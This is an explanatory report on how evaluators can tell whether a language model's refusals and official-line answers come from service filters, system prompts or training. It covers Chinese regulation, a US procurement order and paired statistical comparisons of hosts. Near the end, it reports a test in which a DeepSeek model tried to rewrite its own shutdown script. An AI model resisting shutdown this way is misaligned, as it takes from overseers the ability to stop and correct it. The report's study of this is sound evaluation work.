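# Telling Imposed Content Constraints Apart from Learned Values in Language Models

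## Three questions about where a model's stance comes from

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and search assistants on such models. A *content constraint* is a limit that a law, a regulator or a developer's policy places on what these products may say about given topics. A *value disposition* is a tendency to favour some outcomes or principles across many situations, including ones no content constraint covers.

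Imposed content constraints and learned values can produce the same output. When a model declines a question or repeats an official position, the cause may be a filter around the model, training to refuse, slanted training data, or a disposition that also shapes the model's behavior in other contexts. Evaluators have developed tests to tell these causes apart. Much of the evidence comes from Chinese models, because the Chinese government has published its content rules and anyone can download many of the models. Choices by developers in other countries raise the same problem.

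### One event, several answers

For Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025), reporters asked the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in English what significant event occurred on June 4, 1989, when Chinese troops killed pro-democracy protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. The chatbot replied that it could not answer, and that it was an assistant built to be helpful and harmless. It answered other questions with the Communist Party's official line, and some replies appeared and then vanished. Copies running on people's own computers behaved differently. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes one user's test in which a local copy changed the subject and then repeated propaganda lines.

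DeepSeek's R1 model can produce both refusals and official declarations when researchers run it from its downloaded *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) got a refusal about Tiananmen Square, in the same stock sentences that Radio Free Asia had received, and an official declaration about Taiwan. The refusal in the app may therefore have come from the weights too, so the difference between the app's reply and the local copy's doesn't establish that the app has a filter or that the local copy shows the model's own opinion. Early users also got another stock reply, which Rager and Bau (2025) reproduced in *Auditing AI Bias*. It apologised, then invited the user to chat about maths, coding and logic. The different wording is, by itself, only weak evidence of more than one mechanism. A "local copy" may even be a different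 model, since DeepSeek also released smaller models *distilled* from R1, meaning that it trained them on R1's outputs.

Newer models have kept the pattern, with fewer refusals. Alibaba's downloadable Qwen models still do not acknowledge the Tiananmen crackdown, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026). In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked models from several countries hundreds of politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's latest model refused often, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions. A refusal, a deflection or an empty reply is a *non-answer*; a substantive reply that repeats a government's position as fact is an *official-line answer*. An evaluator who counts only refusals will miss most of what Ozerov found, including the official-line answers.

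### The path of a question

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the parts of a deployed system, which handle a question in a fixed order. The first may be an *input filter*, software that looks for forbidden material and can stop a request before it reaches the model. Chinese companies have a legal motive to use such filters because the state can hold them liable for illegal content even if they didn't know about it, according to ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship*.

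Next the product assembles the text the model will read. It places the operator's instructions, the *system prompt*, before the user's message, and may add earlier conversation or search results. All of this can change the answer without changing the weights. Ozerov added a system prompt stating that the model was running inside a company in a particular country. Some models answered more favourably to China when the prompt named mainland China than when it named the United States.

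Search results can carry their own slant. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports that state-controlled media received 16.7% of AI systems' citations when questions were asked in a country's own language, compared with 6.0% when they were asked in English. A model that summarises such sources faithfully will pass on their account.

The model then turns the assembled text, call it $c$, into probabilities for the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The product picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step, so the probability of a whole reply $y$ is

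$$p_\theta(y \mid c) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid c, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. The weights stay fixed during use. The choice of token usually involves some chance, which means that the same question can bring a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. A single screenshot is one draw from a distribution.

The *output filter* comes last. It checks the model's text and can cut it off or replace it. Lin writes that in DeepSeek's official app, filters on the company's servers check both prompts and replies and overwrite replies on sensitive topics. The vanishing replies that Radio Free Asia saw fit this description well, because something else removed an answer the model had already produced. *Service filter* is the general term for software outside the model that blocks or replaces inputs, outputs or search results.

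### What training has already done

Before a model answers anyone, its developer has trained it in two broad stages. In *pre-training* the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. For a text $w$, training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t}),$$

a quantity that falls as the model gives higher probability to the words that actually came next. The result is a *base model*. It continues text and has had no lessons in how to treat a user.

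Base models already carry a slant from their training text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of an open training collection for passages that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in over 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total. The share ranged from about 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Russian web text on topics such as LGBT rights also leans towards a single state-endorsed view because the law suppresses the alternatives, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model. The model's developers filter this text for that reason.

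*Post-training* then shapes how the model answers users. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers show the model prompts $x$ paired with the responses $y$ they want, and reduce $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the same formula as in pre-training but applied to different text. If the examples pair questions about 1989 with apologies, the model becomes more likely to apologise when asked about it, and this is called *refusal tuning*. If the examples contain official statements, the model becomes more likely to produce them. A later stage, *preference optimisation*, takes pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

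The choice of fine-tuning examples can strongly affect a model's stance. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on two public datasets and classified the models' replies to 550 value-laden questions as support, neutral or oppose. On immigration, training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised one small Llama model's probability of a neutral reply by 0.38, with nearly all of the change in the first 9% of training steps. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, barely changed the probability of a neutral reply and raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15. Preference optimisation with standard data changed little afterwards, because the preferred and rejected responses in such data express nearly the same values and so give the model little information about which values to favour.

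All these stages change the same weights. Lin lists as a misconception the idea that post-training adds a removable filter to a neutral core, because fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and pre-training was never neutral. A developer can simply remove a service filter, but has to train or edit the model to undo refusal tuning.

### Location, scope and origin

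People who ask whether a model is "really" censored, or "really" believes what it says, often run three separate questions together.

*Location* concerns whether the behaviour comes from the weights or from something outside them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that a restriction in a provider's own software affects only that provider's service, while one in the weights is present in every copy. Both can operate at once. The Chinese-language news digest *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), from the anoni.net community, covers two relevant measurements. The company Interpretic AI judged that a downloadable Qwen model censored 98 of 113 sensitive questions in Chinese, and only 4 after the company edited the weights. That places most of the behaviour in the weights, though the figures come from the company that released the edited version. The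 research project SpeechMap, testing an earlier generation, found censorship in the open weights and also many errors from Alibaba's hosted commercial model, which it took as a sign of an extra layer outside the weights.

A system prompt makes it harder to say where a behaviour is located. When Ozerov's prompt named mainland China and the answers shifted, the trigger was in the prompt, but the weights must already have contained the tendency to respond to it. Testing a model without a system prompt can therefore miss behaviour that a prompt would trigger.

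*Scope* is whether the behaviour stops at listed topics or also guides the model elsewhere. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this by writing requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the English requests when the setting was China, 24.0% when it was a foreign democracy and 28.5% when it was fictional. One of them, Kimi, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. A general aversion to petitions would not produce that gap. Simple loyalty to the government would not produce it either, because across all the settings these models also refused 53.7% of requests to organise *in support* of the government.

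These figures tell us less about where the refusals come from. The researchers counted blocks by a provider's content review as refusals, so some of the 86.1% may come from service filters. The contrast between China and elsewhere was also much smaller when they asked in Chinese, partly because the models deflected more often in Chinese and refused outright less often.

The scope of a stance can also extend to work with no political content. According to the anoni.net digest, the company Hirundo had a Qwen coding model write the same web service many times, changing one sentence about the client. At least one standard attack succeeded against 70% of the programs written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. If the difference holds up, it is well outside what a rule on political speech would cover. However, Hirundo picked the task with the clearest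 gap out of eleven, and it has a commercial interest in finding flaws because its business is repairing models.

*Origin* is what caused the model's behaviour. Regulation may have required it, a developer may have chosen it, customers may have wanted it, or it may have come from the training data. Liu, Yu and colleagues decline to say which of these explains their results, because models from different countries also differ in their data, design and developers' choices. Restrictions also arise without any state demanding them, for example from public embarrassment, which looks much like market pressure. Waight and colleagues recall that Google suspended its Gemini model's generation of images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive results.

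Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Refusal tuning is learned and sits in the weights, yet it can be as narrow as a list of banned search terms. A slant from state media also sits in the weights, though nobody imposed it on the model. Waight and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and had research assistants judge which of the two unlabelled replies was more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants picked the reply to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time, as chance would predict, when the questions were unrelated to China. The state had imposed its wording on newspapers, but the researchers think the effect on American models has so far been unintentional.

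The neutral tone in the WildChat experiment combines the answers differently. It is in the weights and appeared across the topics that Bhatia and colleagues studied. They suspect it came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies in that dataset and tended towards neutral, refusal-like answers. A developer could pick up another company's caution this way without deciding to be cautious. An operator could also write a system prompt telling a model to put the employer's interests first in every task. That instruction would be broad but outside the weights.

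### A value disposition that can be tested

Researchers who measure a model's values mostly avoid claims about its inner life. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) defines values, in its instructions to annotators, as character traits or behaviours expressed in text, so a joke counts as humour. This definition is easy to apply but too broad for separating values from imposed constraints, because a single answer repeating an official line would count as a value. Bhatia and colleagues average over many prompts and treat a model's value on a topic as its expected mix of supporting, neutral and opposing replies. This measure depends less on any single answer, but a model trained to take a set position only on Taiwan would still have a "value" about Taiwan.

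*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) notes in its review of the psychology literature that people's values are stable and hold across situations. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) adapt this idea to machines by defining a value as a function, without reference to feelings or beliefs. Given a description $d$ of a scenario and a set $A$ of two possible actions, a value $V$ picks one of them, $V(d, A)$.

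A working definition can build on this. Let $a_V(M, S)$ be the share of scenarios in a set $S$ in which model $M$ takes the action that $V$ recommends, and let $M_0$ be a comparison model. Then $M$ has $V$ as a value disposition to the extent that

$$a_V(M, S) - a_V(M_0, S)$$

stays above zero when $S$ contains only situations that no content rule covers, and when the evaluator varies the wording and the language. A content constraint on its own produces a difference on the listed topics and none beyond them.

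Suppose the value is deference to authority over individual objection. A petition in Beijing is a restricted topic, so a test of the value should use a case outside the restrictions, such as a quarrel between pupils and a head teacher in an invented town. If a model sides with the head teacher noticeably more often than its comparison model, $M_0$, in this and many similar cases, it shows some of the disposition. Official rules tend to be vaguely worded, so using foreign and invented settings is a safer way to avoid restricted topics than guessing where the list ends. The choice of $M_0$ also matters, because there is no neutral model to use as a baseline.

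The test is based on what a model does in a scenario, because the model may describe itself differently from how it acts. In the experiments in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), a model first rates which values advice to a user should encourage, then writes the advice, and the researchers compare the advice with the ratings.

The definition is also much easier to meet than one for belief or desire, because a single measured tendency is enough. Some philosophers, called dispositionalists, hold that to have a desire is just to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. Even on their view, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it, one would have to examine a system's whole set of dispositions before crediting it with beliefs and desires.

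### Does a model have any stance apart from its training?

One objection to any attempt to separate "imposed" from "learned" stances is that everything a model writes comes from its training and its input. Without the refusal tuning, its output would still be the product of other training, on text that somebody also selected. On this view, there is no authentic opinion underneath the imposed one.

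Most of this is right. Lin says much the same about the supposed neutral core, and refusal tuning is itself a kind of learning. But we can distinguish a content constraint from a value disposition without assuming an authentic self, because they differ in scope, which predicts what the model will do next. If Kimi objected to petitions in general, it should have refused the Canadian one, but it helped, as we would expect if its restriction concerns China. A company that wants a model to summarise labour disputes in Brazil has good reason to care which description is correct, whatever the training behind it.

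Liu, Bhatia and colleagues offer some evidence that the effects of training spread in a partly predictable way. This weakens a stronger version of the objection, which holds that the spread is too unpredictable for an evaluator to learn anything about new cases from scope. The researchers trained four base models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured how far each changed the models' choices on 66 values in more than 11,000 scenarios of conflict. Training on one value did shift others. Predicting those shifts by comparing written descriptions of the values was nearly useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05 between predicted and actual shifts. Comparing the base model's internal activity while it applied the values gave 0.45, where the best possible score for any method of this type was about 0.89. Two values with similar descriptions may therefore have little to do with each other inside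 a model, so an evaluator who wants to know how far a stance reaches has to test it on new cases.

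## What China's rules require of the service and of the model

Knowing whether a developer had a legal reason to use a service filter, a system prompt or refusal tuning helps an evaluator decide where to look for a restriction. Two Chinese documents matter most. The *Interim Measures*, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023, are binding but mostly govern services. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, is formally a recommendation, but it sets a pass mark for the model's own output.

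### The Interim Measures, stage by stage

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, set out which services they cover. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, for example through a chatbot app. Article 22 includes services offered through an *API*, an interface that lets other software call the model. The Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, so they don't cover a laboratory's unreleased research model.

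Under Article 4, the main content rule, providers and users must uphold the *core socialist values*, a set of twelve official values that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. It also bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, as well as "fake and harmful information". To prevent discrimination, providers must take measures in algorithm design, in the choice of training data, in training and in the service. The article doesn't specify how to prevent the banned political content, so a company could try to comply with filters alone.

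Articles 7 and 8 cover training. Providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, and must work to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. When people label data by hand, for instance by marking which of two replies is better, the provider must write clear labelling rules, spot-check the labels and train the labellers. The labelling rules must meet the requirements of the Measures as a whole, including the political content rules in Article 4, which can therefore influence post-training. Neither article requires companies to delete pages about 1989 from their training data.

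If a provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating or transmitting the content and remove it, which a service filter can do. The provider must also report to the authorities and correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model. The binding rules can therefore lead to changes in the model's weights, but mainly after a problem has occurred.

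Article 17 requires services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The filing procedure comes from an earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun, 解, 任 and 周 (2026) describe that regulation as the start of China's AI rules.

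### The standard and its list of risks

The letters GB/T mark a recommended national standard, so departing from it doesn't in itself break the law. According to the introduction in CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the standard supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. A company that wants the regulator to accept its filing so has good reason to follow it. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition and fast turnover of models in China.

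The standard's clauses also differ in weight. The main text contains the 5% limit on bad data and the 90% pass mark for output. Most of the test sizes and both refusal thresholds appear only in Appendix B, which is labelled "for Reference". AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) shows that the standard's predecessor, a technical document known as TC260-003, had these figures in its main text. Citing the refusal thresholds as Chinese law overstates their status, because they are reference figures in a standard that is not itself law.

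Appendix A lists 31 types of risk. Eight are classed as violations of core socialist values, and they closely follow the bans in Article 4. Another nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, concern services with special safety needs, such as medical information.

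The heading over the first eight items mentions values, but all eight are types of forbidden content. The standard's tests don't check whether a model favours harmony or patriotism when it advises two neighbours arguing about a fence. A developer can therefore pass using content constraints alone, without giving the model the corresponding values.

### Training data and training

Before collecting data from a source, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, meaning any of the first 29 risks, the provider may not collect from that source. The provider must repeat the check after collection and discard the source if it fails.

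A "source" can be a whole web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, so the rule can remove much more than the offending pages. If six in every hundred articles on a foreign newspaper's site count as harming China's image, the rule excludes the whole site, including its football reports. An evaluator who finds that a model knows little about a subject should consider whether the rule removed it this way before concluding that someone targeted the subject.

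Providers must then filter all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), manual checks or other methods. The appendix allows up to 160 failures in a manual check of 4,000 items. TC260-003 had also barred providers from training on any information that the authorities block under China's internet rules. The 2025 standard has no such clause, though many blocked sites would presumably fail the 5% test anyway.

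In training, the provider must treat the safety of the model's output as one of the main measures of quality. The standard lists safety fine-tuning, which would include refusal tuning, only as an example of how to do this. If problems turn up once the service is running, however, the provider must improve the model through targeted fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs) or other methods.

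Appendix B describes how to check the results:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keyword or classifier | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model-generated content, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Model-generated content, by keyword or classifier | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
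| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The provider draws these questions from banks that it builds itself and updates at least monthly. The bank for generated content needs at least 2,000 questions, and each of the two refusal banks needs at least 500. The provider also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it at least weekly.

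### Why an output filter is not enough

The 90% pass mark applies to "model-generated content", which a note in the standard defines as original content that comes directly from the model and has not been "otherwise processed". If a model writes a forbidden answer and an output filter replaces it with an apology, the user sees a harmless reply, but the assessor should score the original answer. A provider whose raw model fails therefore cannot pass by adding an output filter. It has to change the model or its input.

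Changing the model's input may be a loophole. The definition rules out processing after the model writes its text but does not mention the system prompt, which the model reads beforehand. A provider could argue that a model with political instructions in its system prompt still produces unprocessed output. A pass would therefore suggest, but not prove, that some of the constraint is in the weights.

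The pass mark is also looser on politics than it first appears. The three most political risks are subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability. The question bank needs at least 50 questions on each. In a bank of the minimum size, their share is

$$\frac{3 \times 50}{2000} = 7.5\%.$$

A model could fail every one of these questions, pass all the others and still score about 92.5%. The test of questions the model should refuse is harder to pass this way. At least 20 of its questions must cover each of the same three risks, which is $3 \times 20 / 500 = 12\%$ of the smallest permitted bank, and the model may answer no more than 5% of the whole sample. These calculations use the smallest permitted banks, and a cautious provider would probably write more political questions. But the stronger pressure on political answers comes from a threshold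 in a reference appendix.

The rules are less clear on whether a filter's refusals may count toward the refusal test. TC260-003 placed the duty to refuse among the safety measures for the service. The 2025 standard moved it into the chapter on the model, and Appendix B refers to the *model's* refusal rate. However, the refusal clause does not use the defined term "model-generated content", so a provider might try to count the filter's refusals.

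### The duty to answer

The standard also limits refusals. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal or unhealthy content, and "all other questions shall be answered". The bank of questions that the model should not refuse must cover China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", people the state honours for dying for the country. It must also cover gender, age, occupation and health.

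A developer who follows the standard therefore needs a model that answers many questions about Chinese politics without harming the national image. One obvious way to get this is to fine-tune the model on approved answers, which would produce few refusals and many answers that follow the official line. Ozerov found this pattern in several recent Chinese models. That is some evidence that the standard influenced their training, but commercial pressure could have had the same effect, since customers also dislike refusals.

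The standard doesn't specify which bank a particular question belongs in. One company might treat a question about June 1989 as obviously extreme, while another might put it under history and train the model to give a short official account, and both could pass. Chinese models can therefore answer the same question differently under the same rules.

Unlike TC260-003, the 2025 standard requires the question banks to cover every language the service supports. It sets no minimum for each language, so a provider could write 1,900 questions in Chinese and 100 in English. Evaluators should expect some constraint in English, but they have no reason to expect equal treatment of the two languages.

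### Rules for the running service

The standard requires the service to detect illegal input using keywords, classifiers or other means. If a user keeps entering such material, the provider is to take measures such as suspending the service. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, whereas the 2025 standard lets each provider choose a limit and announce it. Under such a rule, an evaluator who sends hundreds of sensitive questions from one account may get non-answers late in the run because of the account's record, regardless of what the later questions are about. Spreading the questions over several accounts and randomising their order would help detect this.

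Separate rules for models that run on a phone require the device to review generated content with keyword libraries or similar technology, keep safety logs, and update its keywords when it connects to the network. An app that runs on the device can therefore have a service filter even when the phone is offline, so an evaluator shouldn't treat it as equivalent to downloaded weights.

### Filing, inspection and enforcement

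Generative AI services in China now routinely file with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办). Applications that directly call a model already on file register with a local office instead. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 the totals had reached 1,245 and 955, according to the regulator's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

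An application must also display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. Evaluators can use this to see which model an app is supposed to use before they compare the app with a downloaded copy of that model. The two may still have different weights, because a company can keep training a model after filing it.

Article 19 of the Measures requires providers to explain to inspectors the sources and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work, and to provide technical help. The penalties in Article 21 come mostly from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings, public criticism or orders to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Article 20 allows the authorities to take technical measures against foreign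 services that do not comply.

In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its targets included services that had not filed, poor control of training data, weak safety measures and missing labels on AI-generated content. In June 2025 the regulator announced that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed more than 960,000 pieces of content. These totals combine very different offences, including some involving face-swapping tools, so they are weak evidence of how often regulators punish a chatbot for a political answer. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes tighter enforcement in 2026 as well, driven by labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

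The Interim Measures remain the basis for filing, and the Cyberspace Administration cited them in its notice of November 2026. In July 2026 the regulator published a new draft of the general rules for internet services, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2026), with comments due by 2 August. The draft would require all such services to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party and be guided by core socialist values. A summary by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), describes a new section on AI that would ban using algorithms to disrupt public opinion online or evade supervision. The draft would also require services to meet *mandatory* national standards, but GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, so that clause alone would not make it binding.

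### What the rules mean for published weights

Neither the Measures nor the standard mentions the release of model weights. Their duties fall on a "provider", who offers a service to the public. It is unclear whether a Chinese company becomes a provider by putting weights online for anyone to download. If another company uses those weights to build a public chatbot in mainland China, that company is a provider and has to comply. A researcher in Toronto who runs the same weights for an experiment has no duties under either document.

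But developers often also run a public service, and they have little reason to train a completely different model for release. Users abroad who download the weights therefore get the effects of any training that helped the raw model reach the 90% mark, but not the filters, which stay on the company's servers. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) observes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights at release. He lists this, along with surveillance of the Chinese internet and the cost of running the largest models, among the reasons officials probably don't see open releases as a threat to Party rule.

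The government added a registration procedure for AI technology exports in October 2026. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts (商务部, 2026). Until the revised list takes effect, exporters must register before transferring ownership of these technologies abroad or licensing them for use there. The registration form covers the parties, the destination, the technology, its use and the price. The proposed controls exclude technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

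In an interview carried by the state broadcaster, a ministry spokesperson said new open-source releases would get automatic licences (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The spokesperson justified the AI controls mainly by citing the danger of cyberattacks and of losing control of the technology. Within a week, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing (第一财经, *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用*, 2026). In late November, People's Daily celebrated the Chinese company Moonshot's release of the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026).

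DeepSeek has since added its own requirement. Under a policy published on 3 December 2026, approval for its hosted service no longer covers the release of weights, which needs a separate decision, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. The tests concerned shutdown, not censorship, but the difference gives some idea of how much a service layer can hide from someone who tests only the hosted product.

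### An American rule on ideological neutrality

Governments elsewhere also make demands about the political content of models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are politically neutral and truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. Models should not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

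The order binds agencies and applies to companies through their contracts. It does not restrict what a company offers the public, although a company that sells one model to everyone may change it for all its customers. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that sets no pass mark like China's 90%. The guidance relies mainly on vendor documents, such as acceptable-use policies and summaries of how the model works, and on a channel for users to report problems.

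The American rule is harder to turn into a prediction because it depends partly on what the developer intended, which an evaluator cannot determine from a model's answers. The order also allows vendors to meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt or other documentation, so a vendor could comply without changing the weights.

### What an evaluator should expect at each stage

The rules should leave a Chinese base model with patchy knowledge of sensitive subjects. The 5% limit removes whole sources and the filters remove individual texts, but at the permitted error rates a very large collection can still contain a great deal of forbidden material. Even a model that never mentions the Tiananmen crackdown may therefore have been trained on text about it. A base model that knew nothing about the crackdown would suggest more thorough filtering than the standard requires.

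Post-training should produce refusals on questions that the developer considered extreme and acceptable answers on ordinary questions about China. Both should remain when someone runs the downloaded weights with no filter or system prompt. If they disappear, the provider was probably relying on its prompt or filters, and its raw model might not meet the 90% mark. The rules give no reason to expect the same caution about the politics of Canada or an invented country. If it appears there, something else must be contributing, such as training whose effects spread further than the developer intended.

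A hosted service will probably also block inputs, delete replies and suspend accounts. Its behaviour may change from week to week as the provider updates its keywords, even though the model's weights stay the same. Evaluators should therefore date each test and repeat some questions later. If the response to a single phrase changes suddenly with no new model version, that suggests a filter, though the provider may also have changed the system prompt or replaced the model without notice.

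All these expectations describe what a compliant developer would do. Finding out whether the rules caused a model to match these expectations requires other evidence, such as a comparison of models released before and after the Measures.

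## Asking the same question through an app, an API and downloaded weights

The most direct way to find out where a restriction comes from is to keep the weights the same and change the host, meaning the software and machine that run them. An evaluator puts the same questions to the developer's app and API, and to a copy of the weights on a computer the evaluator controls. The app may add a system prompt, a web search and filters. The API usually omits the app's prompt and the search but may keep a filter. The evaluator's own copy has none of these unless the evaluator adds them.

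While studying DeepSeek's R1, Naseh and colleagues took 10,030 questions that R1 had refused or answered with stock praise of China, and gave them to QwQ-32B, a downloadable model from Alibaba. The downloaded copy clearly refused only 13. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's own website, although the researchers didn't quantify the difference. Most of the website's restriction on these questions must therefore have come from something other than the weights.

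With three hosts, the pattern of answers suggests where to look:

| App | Developer's API | Evaluator's copy | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | Answer | Answer | The app's filter, system prompt or search results |
| No answer | No answer | Answer | A filter or prompt that the company applies to all its services |
| No answer | No answer | No answer | Training |
| Answer | Answer | No answer | Different versions or settings, or chance |

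Because sampling involves chance, a single question can easily end up in the wrong row, so the evaluator needs many questions and a way to count them.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 sensitive questions through an app, asks a downloaded copy of the same model the same questions, and records each non-answer.

| | Copy gives no answer | Copy answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
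| **App gives no answer** | 37 | 25 | 62 |
| **App answers** | 4 | 34 | 38 |
| **Total** | 41 | 59 | 100 |

The app fails to answer 62% of the questions and the copy 41%, a difference of 21 percentage points. Since both hosts got the same questions, the difference depends only on the 29 questions where they disagree. Write $b = 25$ for the questions that only the app left unanswered, $c = 4$ for those that only the copy left unanswered, and $n = 100$. The estimated difference and its standard error are

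$$\hat d = \frac{b-c}{n} = 0.21, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{29-4.41}}{100} \approx 0.050.$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 11 to 31 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples instead of pairs would give a wider interval, about 7 to 35.

*McNemar's test* uses the same two numbers to check whether the hosts differ at all. If they didn't, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c) = 441/29 \approx 15.2$, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 4 would happen by chance about once in 10,000 tries.

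The app's filter cannot have caused any of the copy's 41 non-answers, because it runs on the company's servers and the copy runs on the evaluator's computer without contacting them. The cause must be the weights or something in the evaluator's software, such as a default system prompt that came with the download. The evaluator can rule out the second possibility by reading the full text that the software passes to the model.

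The 21 points are harder to interpret. Let $r_i$ be the probability that the model itself declines question $i$, and let $f_i$ be the probability that the service blocks the question when the model would have answered it. If nothing else differs, the copy gives no answer with probability $r_i$, and the app with probability

$$r_i + (1-r_i)f_i.$$

The difference is $(1-r_i)f_i$, so the 21 points estimate how often the service blocks an answer that the model would have given. The share of questions the filter catches can be much larger, because the filter could also catch all 37 questions that neither host answered without changing the table. In this example, the filter could be blocking roughly 21 to 62 of the 100 questions.

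The four questions that only the copy declined help check whether both hosts ran the same model. A filter can add non-answers but not remove them, so with identical weights and no randomness this cell would be empty. Random sampling should produce a few such cases and a similar number in the opposite cell, which is why the estimate subtracts $c$ from $b$. If the copy alone had declined 20 questions, the evaluator would have reason to suspect that the models were different.

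The interval also assumes that the questions are independent. If the evaluator wrote ten versions of each of ten questions, a single banned keyword could decide ten results, and the real uncertainty would be larger. Asking each of 100 questions five times gives a better estimate of $r_i$, but the sample size is still 100. The evaluator should average the five results for each question before computing the interval.

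Another weakness of the table is that it counts official-line answers as answers. Of the 10,030 R1 replies that Naseh and colleagues collected, 97.3% were stock positive statements about China and 2.7% were refusals, so an evaluator should make a second table for official-line answers.

### Signs of a service filter

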